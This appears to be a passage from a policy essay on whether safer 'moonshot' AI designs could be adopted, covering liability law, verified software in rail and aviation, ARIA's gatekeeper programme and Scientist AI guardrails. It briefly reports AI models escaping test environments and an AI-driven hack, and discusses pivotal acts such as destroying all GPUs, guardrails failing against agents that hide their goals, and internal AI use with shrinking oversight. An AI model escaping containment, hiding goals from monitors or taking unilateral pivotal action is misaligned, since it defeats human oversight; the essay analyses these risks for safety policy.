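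The European Union already has binding rules for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a model to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, but the Act sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. In April 2026, The Framework (2026) reported broad agreement between the European Parliament and Council on postponing a separate set of rules, for high-risk uses such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

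AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer can use any design and still comply with laws like these, as long as it writes down how it manages the risks.

### Proposals from the developers themselves

Amodei's November essay, which described the revenue Anthropic had given up, also outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would encourage developers to adopt a safe design only if that design were exempt.

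OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on 30 November for standards to keep people in control. The Next Web reported that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to let a company pass each limit only after it shows adequate safeguards. Of the proposals made in 2026, this one could reward a moonshot most. If a safe design could meet the conditions and mainstream AI could not, the safe design's owner would be allowed to sell a more capable system than anyone else.

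Much would depend on how officials measured ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity would be an even worse measure for moonshots. People are poor at guessing the next word of a document, so an emulated scientist would probably stay within a limit based on perplexity even when running at 1,000 times human speed.

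David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The concern is reasonable, because large developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones can. But Anthropic has also faced the opposite complaint. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests first.

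A developer that lobbied for a law requiring a safe design it owned would find this objection much harder to answer, as SawStop did with table saws. The objection would be weaker if other designs could also meet the safety standard.

### When failing to use a safer design becomes negligent

Environmental law can raise standards as technology improves. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators base limits on some kinds of industrial pollution on the "best available technology economically achievable". A factory can use a different technology as long as it matches the results. If AI law worked this way, one developer's success with a moonshot could tighten the standard for all of them.

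The words "economically achievable" matter because a regulator could hardly expect every developer to switch to brain emulations at $40,000 an hour. The rule could also discourage the research, since a developer that expects a safe design to become compulsory has a reason to avoid building one or to report that its prototype doesn't work.

Courts can reach a similar result without a new law. In March 1928, the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had taken shelter after receiving warnings by radio, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Although carrying one was not yet standard practice, Judge Learned Hand found the tugs at fault in 1932, writing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Kierans and colleagues explain that the decision depended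 on the low cost of a receiver compared with the value of the lost cargo.

By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its rivals used mainstream AI too. Hand later expressed the idea as a formula, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

**cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm**

Suppose a safe design costs a developer $6 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It prevents $9 billion of expected harm a year, so a court should find the developer negligent for not using it. If the court puts the yearly risk from mainstream AI at 0.5 per cent instead, the safe design prevents only $4 billion a year and the developer isn't negligent. Under liability law, a judge or jury therefore still has to estimate the risk, though they will know that one disaster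 has happened.

Product liability law may help more. Many American courts require plaintiffs who claim a product's design is defective to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A successful moonshot would provide one, as long as it did roughly the same job at a tolerable price and its owner would license it. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them (Faegre Drinker, 2025). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were also considering a legal duty of care for AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

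Liability works worst for the disasters that moonshots are meant to prevent. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion when it listed its shares in November. If a company of that size caused $20 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most about 6.5 per cent, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to sue in. At a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $200 billion a year, but the company can expect to lose only $13 billion. It would save money by rejecting a perfectly safe design that cost $20 billion a year, even though the design would prevent ten times that much expected damage.

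The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident, and Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certification. A government could reserve the cap for developers that adopted the safe design, which would reward them before any accident happened. If the design proved less safe than certified, the public would bear most of the loss.

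Lawsuits are also slow. The *T.J. Hooper* judgment came four years after the storm, and four years is a long time in AI.

### Foreign rivals, open weights and internal use

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, complicate national laws. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

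This leaves little room for a performance penalty. If a US law moved American developers to a safe design that performed as well as mainstream AI had a year earlier, a free Chinese model would be about nine months ahead of anything they could sell. The gap would be smaller if open-weight developers depended on copying American models, because their progress would slow too.

Congress could forbid American companies to host or use open-weight models that lack the safer design. Most businesses would obey, but criminals and foreign governments would not, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Fines and lawsuits would achieve little against a foreign developer with no American assets. Within the United States, the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold could leave out a developer that gives its models away and earns little from them. That developer might have to follow only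 its own safety framework.

A rule that applied only at release would not cover systems that developers use internally. A company could sell a safe system to the public while its researchers used mainstream AI to build the next generation. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis warning that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, with less and less human oversight, to speed up their own research.

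The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from it, usually every three months, and the verifiers' assessments and emergency orders would also cover it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators seem better placed to catch a violation because they would test a model before the company itself could use it, but they would still have to know that the model existed. A design rule meant to prevent catastrophes, and not just to improve products, probably has to apply from the start of training.

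### If nobody could deploy AI without a convincing safety solution

Some people expect governments to allow only AI that is accepted as safe, rather than leave mainstream AI as the default and use the law to push developers away from it. They argue that society cares a great deal about safety, and that no government would let a company deploy AI that serious experts thought had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, just as none would approve a drug with that risk. The public might ignore the danger for years and then react within weeks, as it did to Covid-19. If they are right, a company with a safety solution that nearly everyone accepted would win the market because it would be the only one allowed to sell.

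This argument turns a moonshot's greatest weakness into a minor one. A developer choosing between the two designs would prefer the safe one whenever

**chance that the government blocks mainstream AI > share of revenue lost by using the safe design**

A safe design that earned 90 per cent as much as mainstream AI would be the better choice for a developer if the chance of mainstream AI being blocked were above 10 per cent. If the safe design earned only 16.9 per cent as much, which is Dalrymple's figure, that chance would have to be above 83 per cent. Even a temporary block could be expensive. If a model earns most of its money in the year before its replacement arrives, a six-month delay costs the developer about half of that money.

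Events in 2026 give the argument some support. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on criteria it hasn't specified. In July, after a hack by an OpenAI model, members of the House proposed a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By October, the Republican chairman of the House committee responsible for such bills also supported a kill switch (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In September, lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban could also cover a safe design if it applied to any system above a certain level of ability.

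But governments have not stopped mainstream AI. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra after the summer's escapes from test environments, and developers have generally got past objections by adding safeguards to existing models. For a moonshot to win the market this way, officials would have to block mainstream AI, refuse to accept improved safeguards, and recognise the moonshot's evidence as better.

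A proof of safety might not persuade officials who can't judge the world model it relies on, especially if experts publicly disagreed about it. Officials might find a long record of use without accidents more convincing, and mainstream AI would have the longer record. Until regulators specify what evidence they require, a developer can't know whether paying for a safer design would get its model released any sooner. Moonshot funders could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing with regulators on the evidence well before the research is finished.

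## Verified AI in critical infrastructure, and whether adoption would spread from there

Industries like aviation and rail are the most likely first customers for guaranteed safe AI. Their regulators have told suppliers for decades what evidence they require before safety-critical software goes into service. Failures are extremely expensive, and many of the tasks are narrow enough for engineers to specify. Whether anyone else would follow these industries is much less certain.

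### When a verified controller pays for itself

Suppose a regional grid operator can buy either an ordinary AI controller or a verified one. The verified one costs an extra £3 million to build, or £0.3 million a year over ten years. Keeping its world model up to date costs £0.7 million a year, and its caution costs £2 million a year in lost output. The total extra cost is £3 million a year.

The operator can compare this with the expected damage the controller prevents, as in Hand's formula for negligence. If a major blackout costs £500 million, the verified controller pays for itself when it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 0.6 percentage points. The table shows three invented cases:

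| Case | Operator's loss from a blackout | Yearly chance, ordinary AI | Yearly chance, verified AI | Expected saving a year | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator bears the whole loss | £500m | 1% | 0.2% | £4m | £3m |
| World model misses a cause of blackouts | £500m | 1% | 0.5% | £2.5m | £3m |
| Customers bear four-fifths of the loss | £100m | 1% | 0.2% | £0.8m | £3m |

Only the first operator would buy the verified controller. In the third case it would still be worth buying for society as a whole, so a regulator would have good reason to require it or to make the operator pay for blackouts.

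Cheaper proofs would change little here, because two-thirds of the extra cost is lost output. A better world model that halved the lost output would save £1 million a year, more than three times what would be saved if the controller cost nothing to build. A business whose failures cost little could not justify the expense. For example, a travel agency whose chatbot makes 20 mistakes a year, at £5,000 each, could save at most £100,000 a year.

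A regulator can also change what the verified controller competes with. If ordinary AI isn't allowed to run the grid, the alternative is the operator's existing software. Suppose that, compared with that software, ordinary AI would save £10 million a year and the verified version £7 million. The operator would then want the verified version for the savings alone, whatever its view of the risk of blackouts.

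### Proved software on trains and aircraft

Something similar happened in Paris in 1989. RATP, the city's transport operator, wanted to run trains every two minutes instead of every two and a half on a crowded suburban line, which meant 25 per cent more trains. This required new control software. RATP wasn't satisfied with testing alone, so engineers also proved parts of the software correct. The proofs helped RATP carry more passengers without building another line.

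Engineers used a technique called the B method to develop software for Line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in 1998. They started with an abstract specification, for example that two trains may never occupy the same stretch of track. They then added details in stages, such as how the software records each train's position, and proved at each stage that the new version met the previous one. The final version was detailed enough to translate automatically into Ada. The engineers skipped the usual tests of individual pieces of code and found no errors in the proved software during later testing or the line's first years of operation.

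Jean-Raymond Abrial, who created the B method, later compared Line 14 with a driverless shuttle at Roissy airport that opened in 2007:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed human help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Work on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

These figures leave out the work of writing the specifications and the intermediate versions, so they understate the full effort. Even so, they are far below the 20 person-years for seL4's much smaller kernel. One reason is that the metro engineers designed their software from the start to be easy to prove.

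Aviation authorities rely more on testing and inspection. They sort software into five levels according to how much harm its failure could do, and the industry's standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical level. A system failure that could destroy the aircraft must happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could show this only after about 3 billion hours without such a failure, so the authorities mostly judge how carefully the developers wrote and checked the software.

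Proofs have gradually become part of that evidence. In 2003, French researchers used their analysis tool, Astrée, to show that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines of C, was free of errors such as division by zero. The analysis took 80 minutes. Airbus later replaced some tests of the A380's software with proofs, and in 2011 a supplement to the aviation standard set out how other developers could do the same.

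Certification is still only as good as the requirements behind it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented either crash.

### Letting a simple controller take over

A large neural network doesn't fit aviation's rules well, because engineers can't trace each of its weights to a requirement. One solution is to give the network a simpler backup controller, like the one behind a gatekeeper. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach in 2001, using the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller used sophisticated new control rules, while a secondary one used simpler rules based on the older 747's.

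The performance penalty depends on how much of the time the simple controller is in charge. If it produces 70 per cent as much output as the complex one and is in charge 2 per cent of the time, the operator loses 0.6 per cent of the output. If it is in charge half the time, the loss is 15 per cent.

The US Air Force has used a related system on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots. The designers ranked not impeding the pilot above avoiding collisions, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system doesn't have a full mathematical proof, but it works without a model of the pilot's mind, and a similar safeguard for a neural network would not require understanding the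 network.

### DARPA's attempts to hack its own helicopter

The best-known test of verified software under attack is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS, 2012–2017). It used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can also carry pilots. Fisher describes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* how professional hackers attacked both aircraft at the start of the programme and again at the end of each of its three 18-month phases. The hackers had the source code and documentation and attended design meetings.

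At first, they easily took control of both aircraft. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), Boeing's engineers had been confident the helicopter was immune.

The researchers then ran the helicopter's mission computer on seL4, which divided it into two partitions. One held the critical software, including the code for communicating with the ground and with the flight-control computer. The other ran the camera on ordinary Linux. The researchers also proved that the aircraft would reject malformed or unauthenticated messages and act on any authenticated message it received.

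The hackers had six weeks to break into the modified helicopter and failed. DARPA then let them run any code they liked inside the camera's partition, but they couldn't break out of it. They failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots on board. The pilots noticed no difference in performance from the original software.

This is unusually good evidence of security, because the hackers knew the system well and had beaten its earlier version. But the proofs covered only certain attacks. For example, the guarantee about authenticated messages applies to messages the helicopter receives, so it would not stop an enemy from jamming the radio.

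The helicopter also shows how operators can avoid replacing a whole system. Engineers rebuild the critical parts and isolate the rest, which Fisher, who founded the programme, compares to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. This can still be a lot of work. DARPA reports that researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) attributes recent progress in verification partly to writing code and proofs together instead of verifying existing software. AI has since made it much more practical to verify existing software.

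### ARIA's attempt to get verified AI into use

HACMS verified ordinary software, but ARIA's £59 million programme had the harder goal of getting an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee into everyday use. In the original thesis, Dalrymple set out to refute the claim that the economy would adopt only mainstream AI. The test would be whether an organisation maintained "an actual production deployment in practice".

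The criteria for applications ruled out most of the economy. The problem had to be one that scientists already understood well, and one where small measurement errors wouldn't make behaviour unpredictable. Unreliability had to be a serious barrier to using AI, and better control had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The problem also had to come in a range of sizes, from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and engineers had to have an existing controller for comparison. The data had to be free of systemic bias, or the team had to have a plan for dealing with it. Electricity grids and supply chains fit these criteria well, but a general-purpose assistant doesn't.

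ARIA funded preparatory work in several of these areas. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to build test problems and training software for AI that coordinates many small devices on the grid, such as batteries. The project's results include a method for coordinating these devices within the network's limits.

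The programme changed course before any of this work reached a full-scale demonstration. In November 2025, ARIA published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why it had cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. He had told colleagues that ARIA would probably select no team, and its chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

ARIA then dropped the next round of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. According to the web page for Dalrymple's programme, rapid progress had since disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

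In the May 2026 thesis, Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann similarly concluded that governments were now less likely to reach a timely international agreement on gatekeepers, so she turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires.

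The £20 million call for proposals that followed offered most teams £2.5 to £3.5 million each. Each team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent hackers attack it for a week, and the team then spends a final week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. In the call, ARIA describes adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users as the "ultimate test of success" for Dalrymple's old programme. By October, ARIA was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

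By December 2026, ARIA had not announced a production deployment of AI under a gatekeeper. The cybersecurity projects could not have started before September, so it was too early to judge them. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to certify systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

ARIA chose some of the most favourable applications it could find and still changed its plans within two years, which shows how hard it is to keep a safe design relevant while mainstream AI advances. Its experience doesn't show whether a grid operator would have bought verified AI, because ARIA never offered one a finished system.

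### How a successful demonstration could spread

ARIA told applicants that its demonstrations should encourage others to repeat the results in more industries. This could happen in several ways, and the earlier projects provide some evidence for each.

Adoption could spread from critical infrastructure partly because the tools become cheaper. ARIA releases its toolkit as open source by default, so later users wouldn't have to pay to develop it again. Experience also seems to reduce the work. In the Paris projects, manual proof work per line of code fell by about 65 per cent between Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle. AI should reduce it much further.

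Dalrymple also expects frontier developers to use ARIA's toolkit to train their models. A proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests. Developers could then improve verification even if they only wanted more capable models.

A demonstration can also change what people believe is possible. Fisher credits HACMS with prompting a clause in a 2018 US defence law that required the Pentagon to study HACMS's methods. Nearly a decade after the helicopter tests, ARIA cited them to justify its cybersecurity call, and Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive. The tests influenced funders and researchers, but changing what most companies buy would be a much larger effect.

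New standards would probably have a larger effect, because they can turn one company's success into something every supplier has to consider. Aviation's 2011 supplement let developers use proofs without persuading officials from scratch. Ammann points out that a proof is useful only to people who are willing to act on it. A common standard for AI certificates could let a regulator accept a supplier's proof, or let one company build on another's verified component, without repeating the verification.

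### Why adoption may stop at specialist markets

HACMS spread slowly. The U.S. Army's *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* describes how the Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, flew in an autonomous Black Hawk helicopter in July 2024, seven years after the programme had ended. After landing, she asked how to protect such aircraft from hackers, and DARPA's director told her about HACMS. DARPA has applied HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving trucks, but in 2025 it was still urging the Pentagon to adopt them quickly.

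DARPA admits that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and require scarce expertise. Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters) that formal methods "remain a specialist's instrument". The B method is still used mainly in railways, though its success on Line 14 has been public for more than 25 years.

AI will lower some of these costs, but the cost of modelling each new application may remain. Suppose a toolkit costs £20 million to develop and each user also needs a world model costing £1 million. The average cost per user would be £1.2 million with 100 users and £1.02 million with 1,000, only 15 per cent less. Wider adoption would make verification much cheaper only if users could also share their models, as neighbouring grid operators might.

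The larger problem is that success in these markets doesn't make general tasks easier to specify. ARIA's criteria excluded problems that scientists don't yet understand, which include most of the tasks frontier developers are competing on.

### When the danger comes from somewhere else

A catastrophe would probably come from a powerful general model rather than from the software that balances a grid. A country could verify every controller in its power stations and still suffer a pandemic someone designed with an ordinary AI model. The verified systems' good safety record might also make people complacent about AI systems that haven't been verified.

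Supporters reply that hardened infrastructure limits what a dangerous model can do. To cause a blackout, an AI system would have to get into the grid's computers, and verified software could close many of the ways in. The helicopter tests support this argument, because the hackers had complete control of the camera's software but could not control the flight. Infrastructure built this way could survive an attack on one part, even if nobody had made the attacking model any safer.

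But attackers can often avoid the software's defences, for example by deceiving staff or compromising suppliers. ARIA's call for proposals estimates that attacks that don't rely on such methods account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. If verification stopped 80 per cent of these purely technical attacks, it would prevent about 28 per cent of the total cost. The figure would be lower if attackers who found the software secure switched to deceiving people.

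Hardening also would not stop an AI system that already had permission to act. If the helicopter's operators had put an untrustworthy AI system in charge of the ground station, the verified software would have carried out that system's authenticated commands.

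## Using a safe but weaker AI to reduce danger instead of to compete

Hardening a power grid still leaves dangerous AI in the world. Some researchers hope to use a safe system more ambitiously, to end the acute risk period altogether. Such a system wouldn't have to be as good or as cheap as mainstream AI, because it wouldn't need customers. The argument rests on four premises:

- A safe AI system could do some task that ends the acute risk period.
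- The task needs less ability than rivals' AI systems have.
- Somebody will pay for it.
- The act itself is acceptable.

These premises are hard to satisfy together. A task powerful enough to stop every dangerous project would probably alarm most governments and require very capable AI, while the tasks a weaker system can do tend to remove only part of the danger.

### Pivotal acts

*Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment, sets out Yudkowsky's version. A pivotal act is one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, usually by settling whether advanced AI turns out well or by greatly improving the odds that it does. The definition is deliberately strict, so that researchers can't justify easy work by claiming that it might help indirectly. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not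 pivotal. The entry excludes, for example, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

Arbital also describes an AI system that can output only proofs of theorems its operators chose in advance. A checker examines each proof and then discards it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as safe as a powerful AI system could be, but according to Arbital, there is no obvious way to save the world with it.

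A safe but weaker AI could reduce danger by uploading human researchers. In the entry's example, a limited AI system scans 50 researchers' brains and runs them at 10,000 times human speed, so each could do more than 800 years of alignment work in a month. But the AI system would first have to invent the technology. At $40,000 per hour of an emulation's thought, running all 50 would then cost $20 billion per hour of real time.

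In a passage quoted in Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that "there are no pivotal weak acts." A pivotal act must be powerful enough to stop every other AI project, and his bluntest example is destroying all the world's GPUs. A weak one would also have to be easy enough for a weak and therefore safe system, yet beyond what people can already do themselves. He sees no reason why such an act should exist.

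This is a serious problem for the premise that a weaker system would be enough. But Yudkowsky assumes that the safe developer faces opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want the problem solved. A weaker system might suffice if governments cooperated, or if several partial defences together made the danger tolerable.

### Dalrymple's plan for the acute risk period

Dalrymple's plan relied on cooperation from the start. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) describes an early version. AI models just short of human level would help scientists turn existing knowledge into an enormous world model, which people would check line by line. Governments and other stakeholders would negotiate what an AI system should do and must never do. Developers would then train the system inside the world model, prove that it respected these limits, and run it for perhaps a week at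 a time.

The specification would be easier to write because it would cover only preventing catastrophes. Dalrymple compares this with protecting people's hearing, which requires a limit of 80 decibels but no theory of music. The system could stop violence or pandemics, which cross the boundary of a person's body, but it probably couldn't cure cancer, which starts inside the body.

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed ending the acute risk period by using contained systems to defend humanity against rogue AI. The plan needed extensive cooperation from competitors. It called for an international consortium by 2029, and Kolly and Segerie thought major developers would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. In 2026, after leaving ARIA, Dalrymple said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he no longer thought such coordination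 was politically feasible. One reason was China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment, which gives its leaders hope of catching up. He also thought the technology would be ready too late.

Dalrymple now expects dangerous and well-behaved AI systems to exist side by side. The well-behaved ones would use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other and form a coalition against the rest. Verification would then support mainstream AI instead of replacing it, and the plan would work only if much of mainstream AI were trustworthy. Dalrymple believes it will be, and puts the chance of doom below 5 per cent. But much of his evidence comes from his conversations with models, and he admits that he can't transfer it to others. His optimism also weakens the commercial case for a safe design. In his game, players who put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 5 per cent would give up only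 about 4 per cent of its value to avoid that risk.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, founded the non-profit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that ordinary models learn to imitate people and then to win their approval, and that either kind of training could give them goals nobody intended. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain what people write. If a web page describes a medicine as harmless, the system would learn that somebody claimed this and estimate separately whether it is true.

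The predictor's training would reward it for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what happens in the world after it answers, so it would have no incentive to make a false prediction to influence people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, argues that under stated conditions this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and the training penalises the errors this would involve.

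Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other AI. Suppose an operator sets the highest acceptable chance of harm at 1 in 10,000. If an AI agent proposes to order a chemical and Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000, the guardrail blocks the order.

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is narrower than saying there is no alignment tax, because the guardrail would still use computing power and block some harmless actions. LawZero also acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

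The guardrail is also subject to competitive pressure, because it protects people only from AI systems whose developers install it, and those developers would weigh its drawbacks much as Anthropic weighed those of its classifiers. It also has to predict the effects of actions by a system that may be more capable than it is. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which first proposed the guardrail, leaves open whether the guardrail would be enough if the agent hid its goals.

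Scientist AI fits the argument better as a research tool. A charity or government could use it to work on vaccines, cybersecurity or alignment without any frontier developer's consent, even if no company wanted to buy it.

### How much ability each task needs

Less ambitious programmes try to make society harder to harm. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents this work as a backup plan for when the safeguards on AI models fail. The table gives rough judgements of how these programmes compare with the more ambitious ones.

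| Task | Ability needed | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling all rival AI hardware | Enough to overcome the defences of every major state | Most of it, until somebody rebuilds |
| Running 50 researchers at 10,000 times human speed | Decades of progress in neuroscience and computing | None directly, but it buys research time |
| Dalrymple's original plan | Nearly human-level AI and an immense world model | Most of it, if all major developers join |
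| Guarding other AI systems | Enough to foresee the effects of their actions | Harm from the systems that it guards |
| Proving software secure | Available now where a good specification exists | Attacks through flaws that the proof covers |
| Detecting new pathogens | Modest, since much of the work is collecting and sequencing samples | Part of the harm from each outbreak |
| Verifying an AI agreement | Modest, but inspectors need access to computers | Cheating by those who signed |

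Even the modest tasks can be valuable. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier leaves one-sixteenth as many cases to contain. But none of the last three tasks would end the acute risk period on its own.

Dalrymple has suggested using very capable AI for a task that is easy to specify, such as running factories that make protective masks. Engineers would have to prove only that the factory's robots make masks and nothing else, rather than that a genetic sequence is harmless. To stop the AI from hiding anything in the design, they could add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one best answer remained. One reviewer of his earlier plan found it implausible that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe.

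He estimates that tasks with a unique answer of this kind generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. That is far too little for a safe system to replace mainstream AI, but these tasks may include much of the work needed for defence.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

A weak defender can sometimes make up for its lack of ability by using more computing power. Whether this works depends on how much it costs to stop an attack. In a simple model, defence succeeds if

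**defenders' computing advantage × relative ability of their AI ≥ cost of stopping an attack / cost of the attack**

Suppose defenders have 20 times as much computing power as attackers, but their safe AI does only a quarter as much useful work with each unit of it. Their effective advantage is then 20 × 0.25, or 5. The outcome depends on the last part of the formula:

| Cost of stopping a $1 attack | Least relative ability the safe AI needs | Outcome at a quarter of the attackers' ability |
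|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2.5% | Defence succeeds easily |
| $2 | 10% | Defence succeeds |
| $10 | 50% | Defence fails |
| $40 | 200% | Defence fails |

The gap in ability hardly matters when stopping an attack costs 50 cents. At $10, defenders with the weaker AI fail, but they would succeed if their AI matched the attackers'. At $40, they would fail even with an equally capable AI.

The model assumes that more computing can replace skill. This isn't always true, since a thousand copies of an AI system may all miss the same flaw.

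### Cybersecurity in 2026

In 2026, AI can find software flaws for attackers to exploit or for developers to repair, so the same ability can help both sides. Developers have the source code and can start looking before they release a program. But attackers can use a new flaw immediately, while a hospital may take weeks to install the fix.

A weaker AI system is at a serious disadvantage in a race to find flaws. Suppose the attackers' system can find 100 flaws in a program and the defenders' system can find 90 of them. After the developers repair those 90, the attackers can still break in through any one of the other ten.

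Verified software avoids this race because a proof also rules out attacks that nobody has thought of. This is why DARPA's hackers failed to break into the helicopter even though they knew its software well. The defenders' AI system has to be good enough to write the proof, but it doesn't have to be as inventive as the attackers'. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that cyberattacks are the only kind of attack that is fundamentally defendable. He thinks engineered diseases are harder to defend against. But like proofs, masks and filtered air in buildings can work against threats that nobody has identified.

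This defence gives little support to the argument that the world needs a new kind of AI, since Claude, a mainstream model, wrote the largest proofs of 2026. The moonshot's most useful products for this defence are therefore its verification tools, which work with whichever AI is best at proofs.

### Whether safe AI could copy its rivals' strategies

Even after a failed attack, a dangerous AI system could keep gathering money, computers and allies. Christiano considers this longer contest in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one. If that is true, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources and have AI they can trust should keep roughly 99 per cent of the influence without needing a pivotal act.

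A weaker safe system can't copy everything its rivals do. Suppose it starts with 99 per cent of resources and increases them by 10 per cent a year, while unaligned AI starts with the other 1 per cent and grows by 20 per cent a year. The unaligned AI catches up after about 53 years. If the unaligned AI doubles its resources every year instead, it catches up in less than eight. A large head start could therefore protect people through a short acute risk period but not indefinitely.

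The assumption can fail even between equals. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts Christiano's list of failure cases by cause. Some goals are easier to check, which makes it easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue them. Profit, for example, is much easier to measure than human welfare. Simple goals are also easier to coordinate around. Some human values depend on people staying alive to work out what they want, while an unaligned AI may not need any people. An AI system that cares little about destruction can also threaten to destroy what others value.

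Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* illustrates a related problem with a small game. Player A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 per cent chance of victory and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

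B would press the button, because pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing the button and 2 from surrendering. A surrenders because it cares more than B about avoiding disaster, even though it has the same weapon and could use it first.

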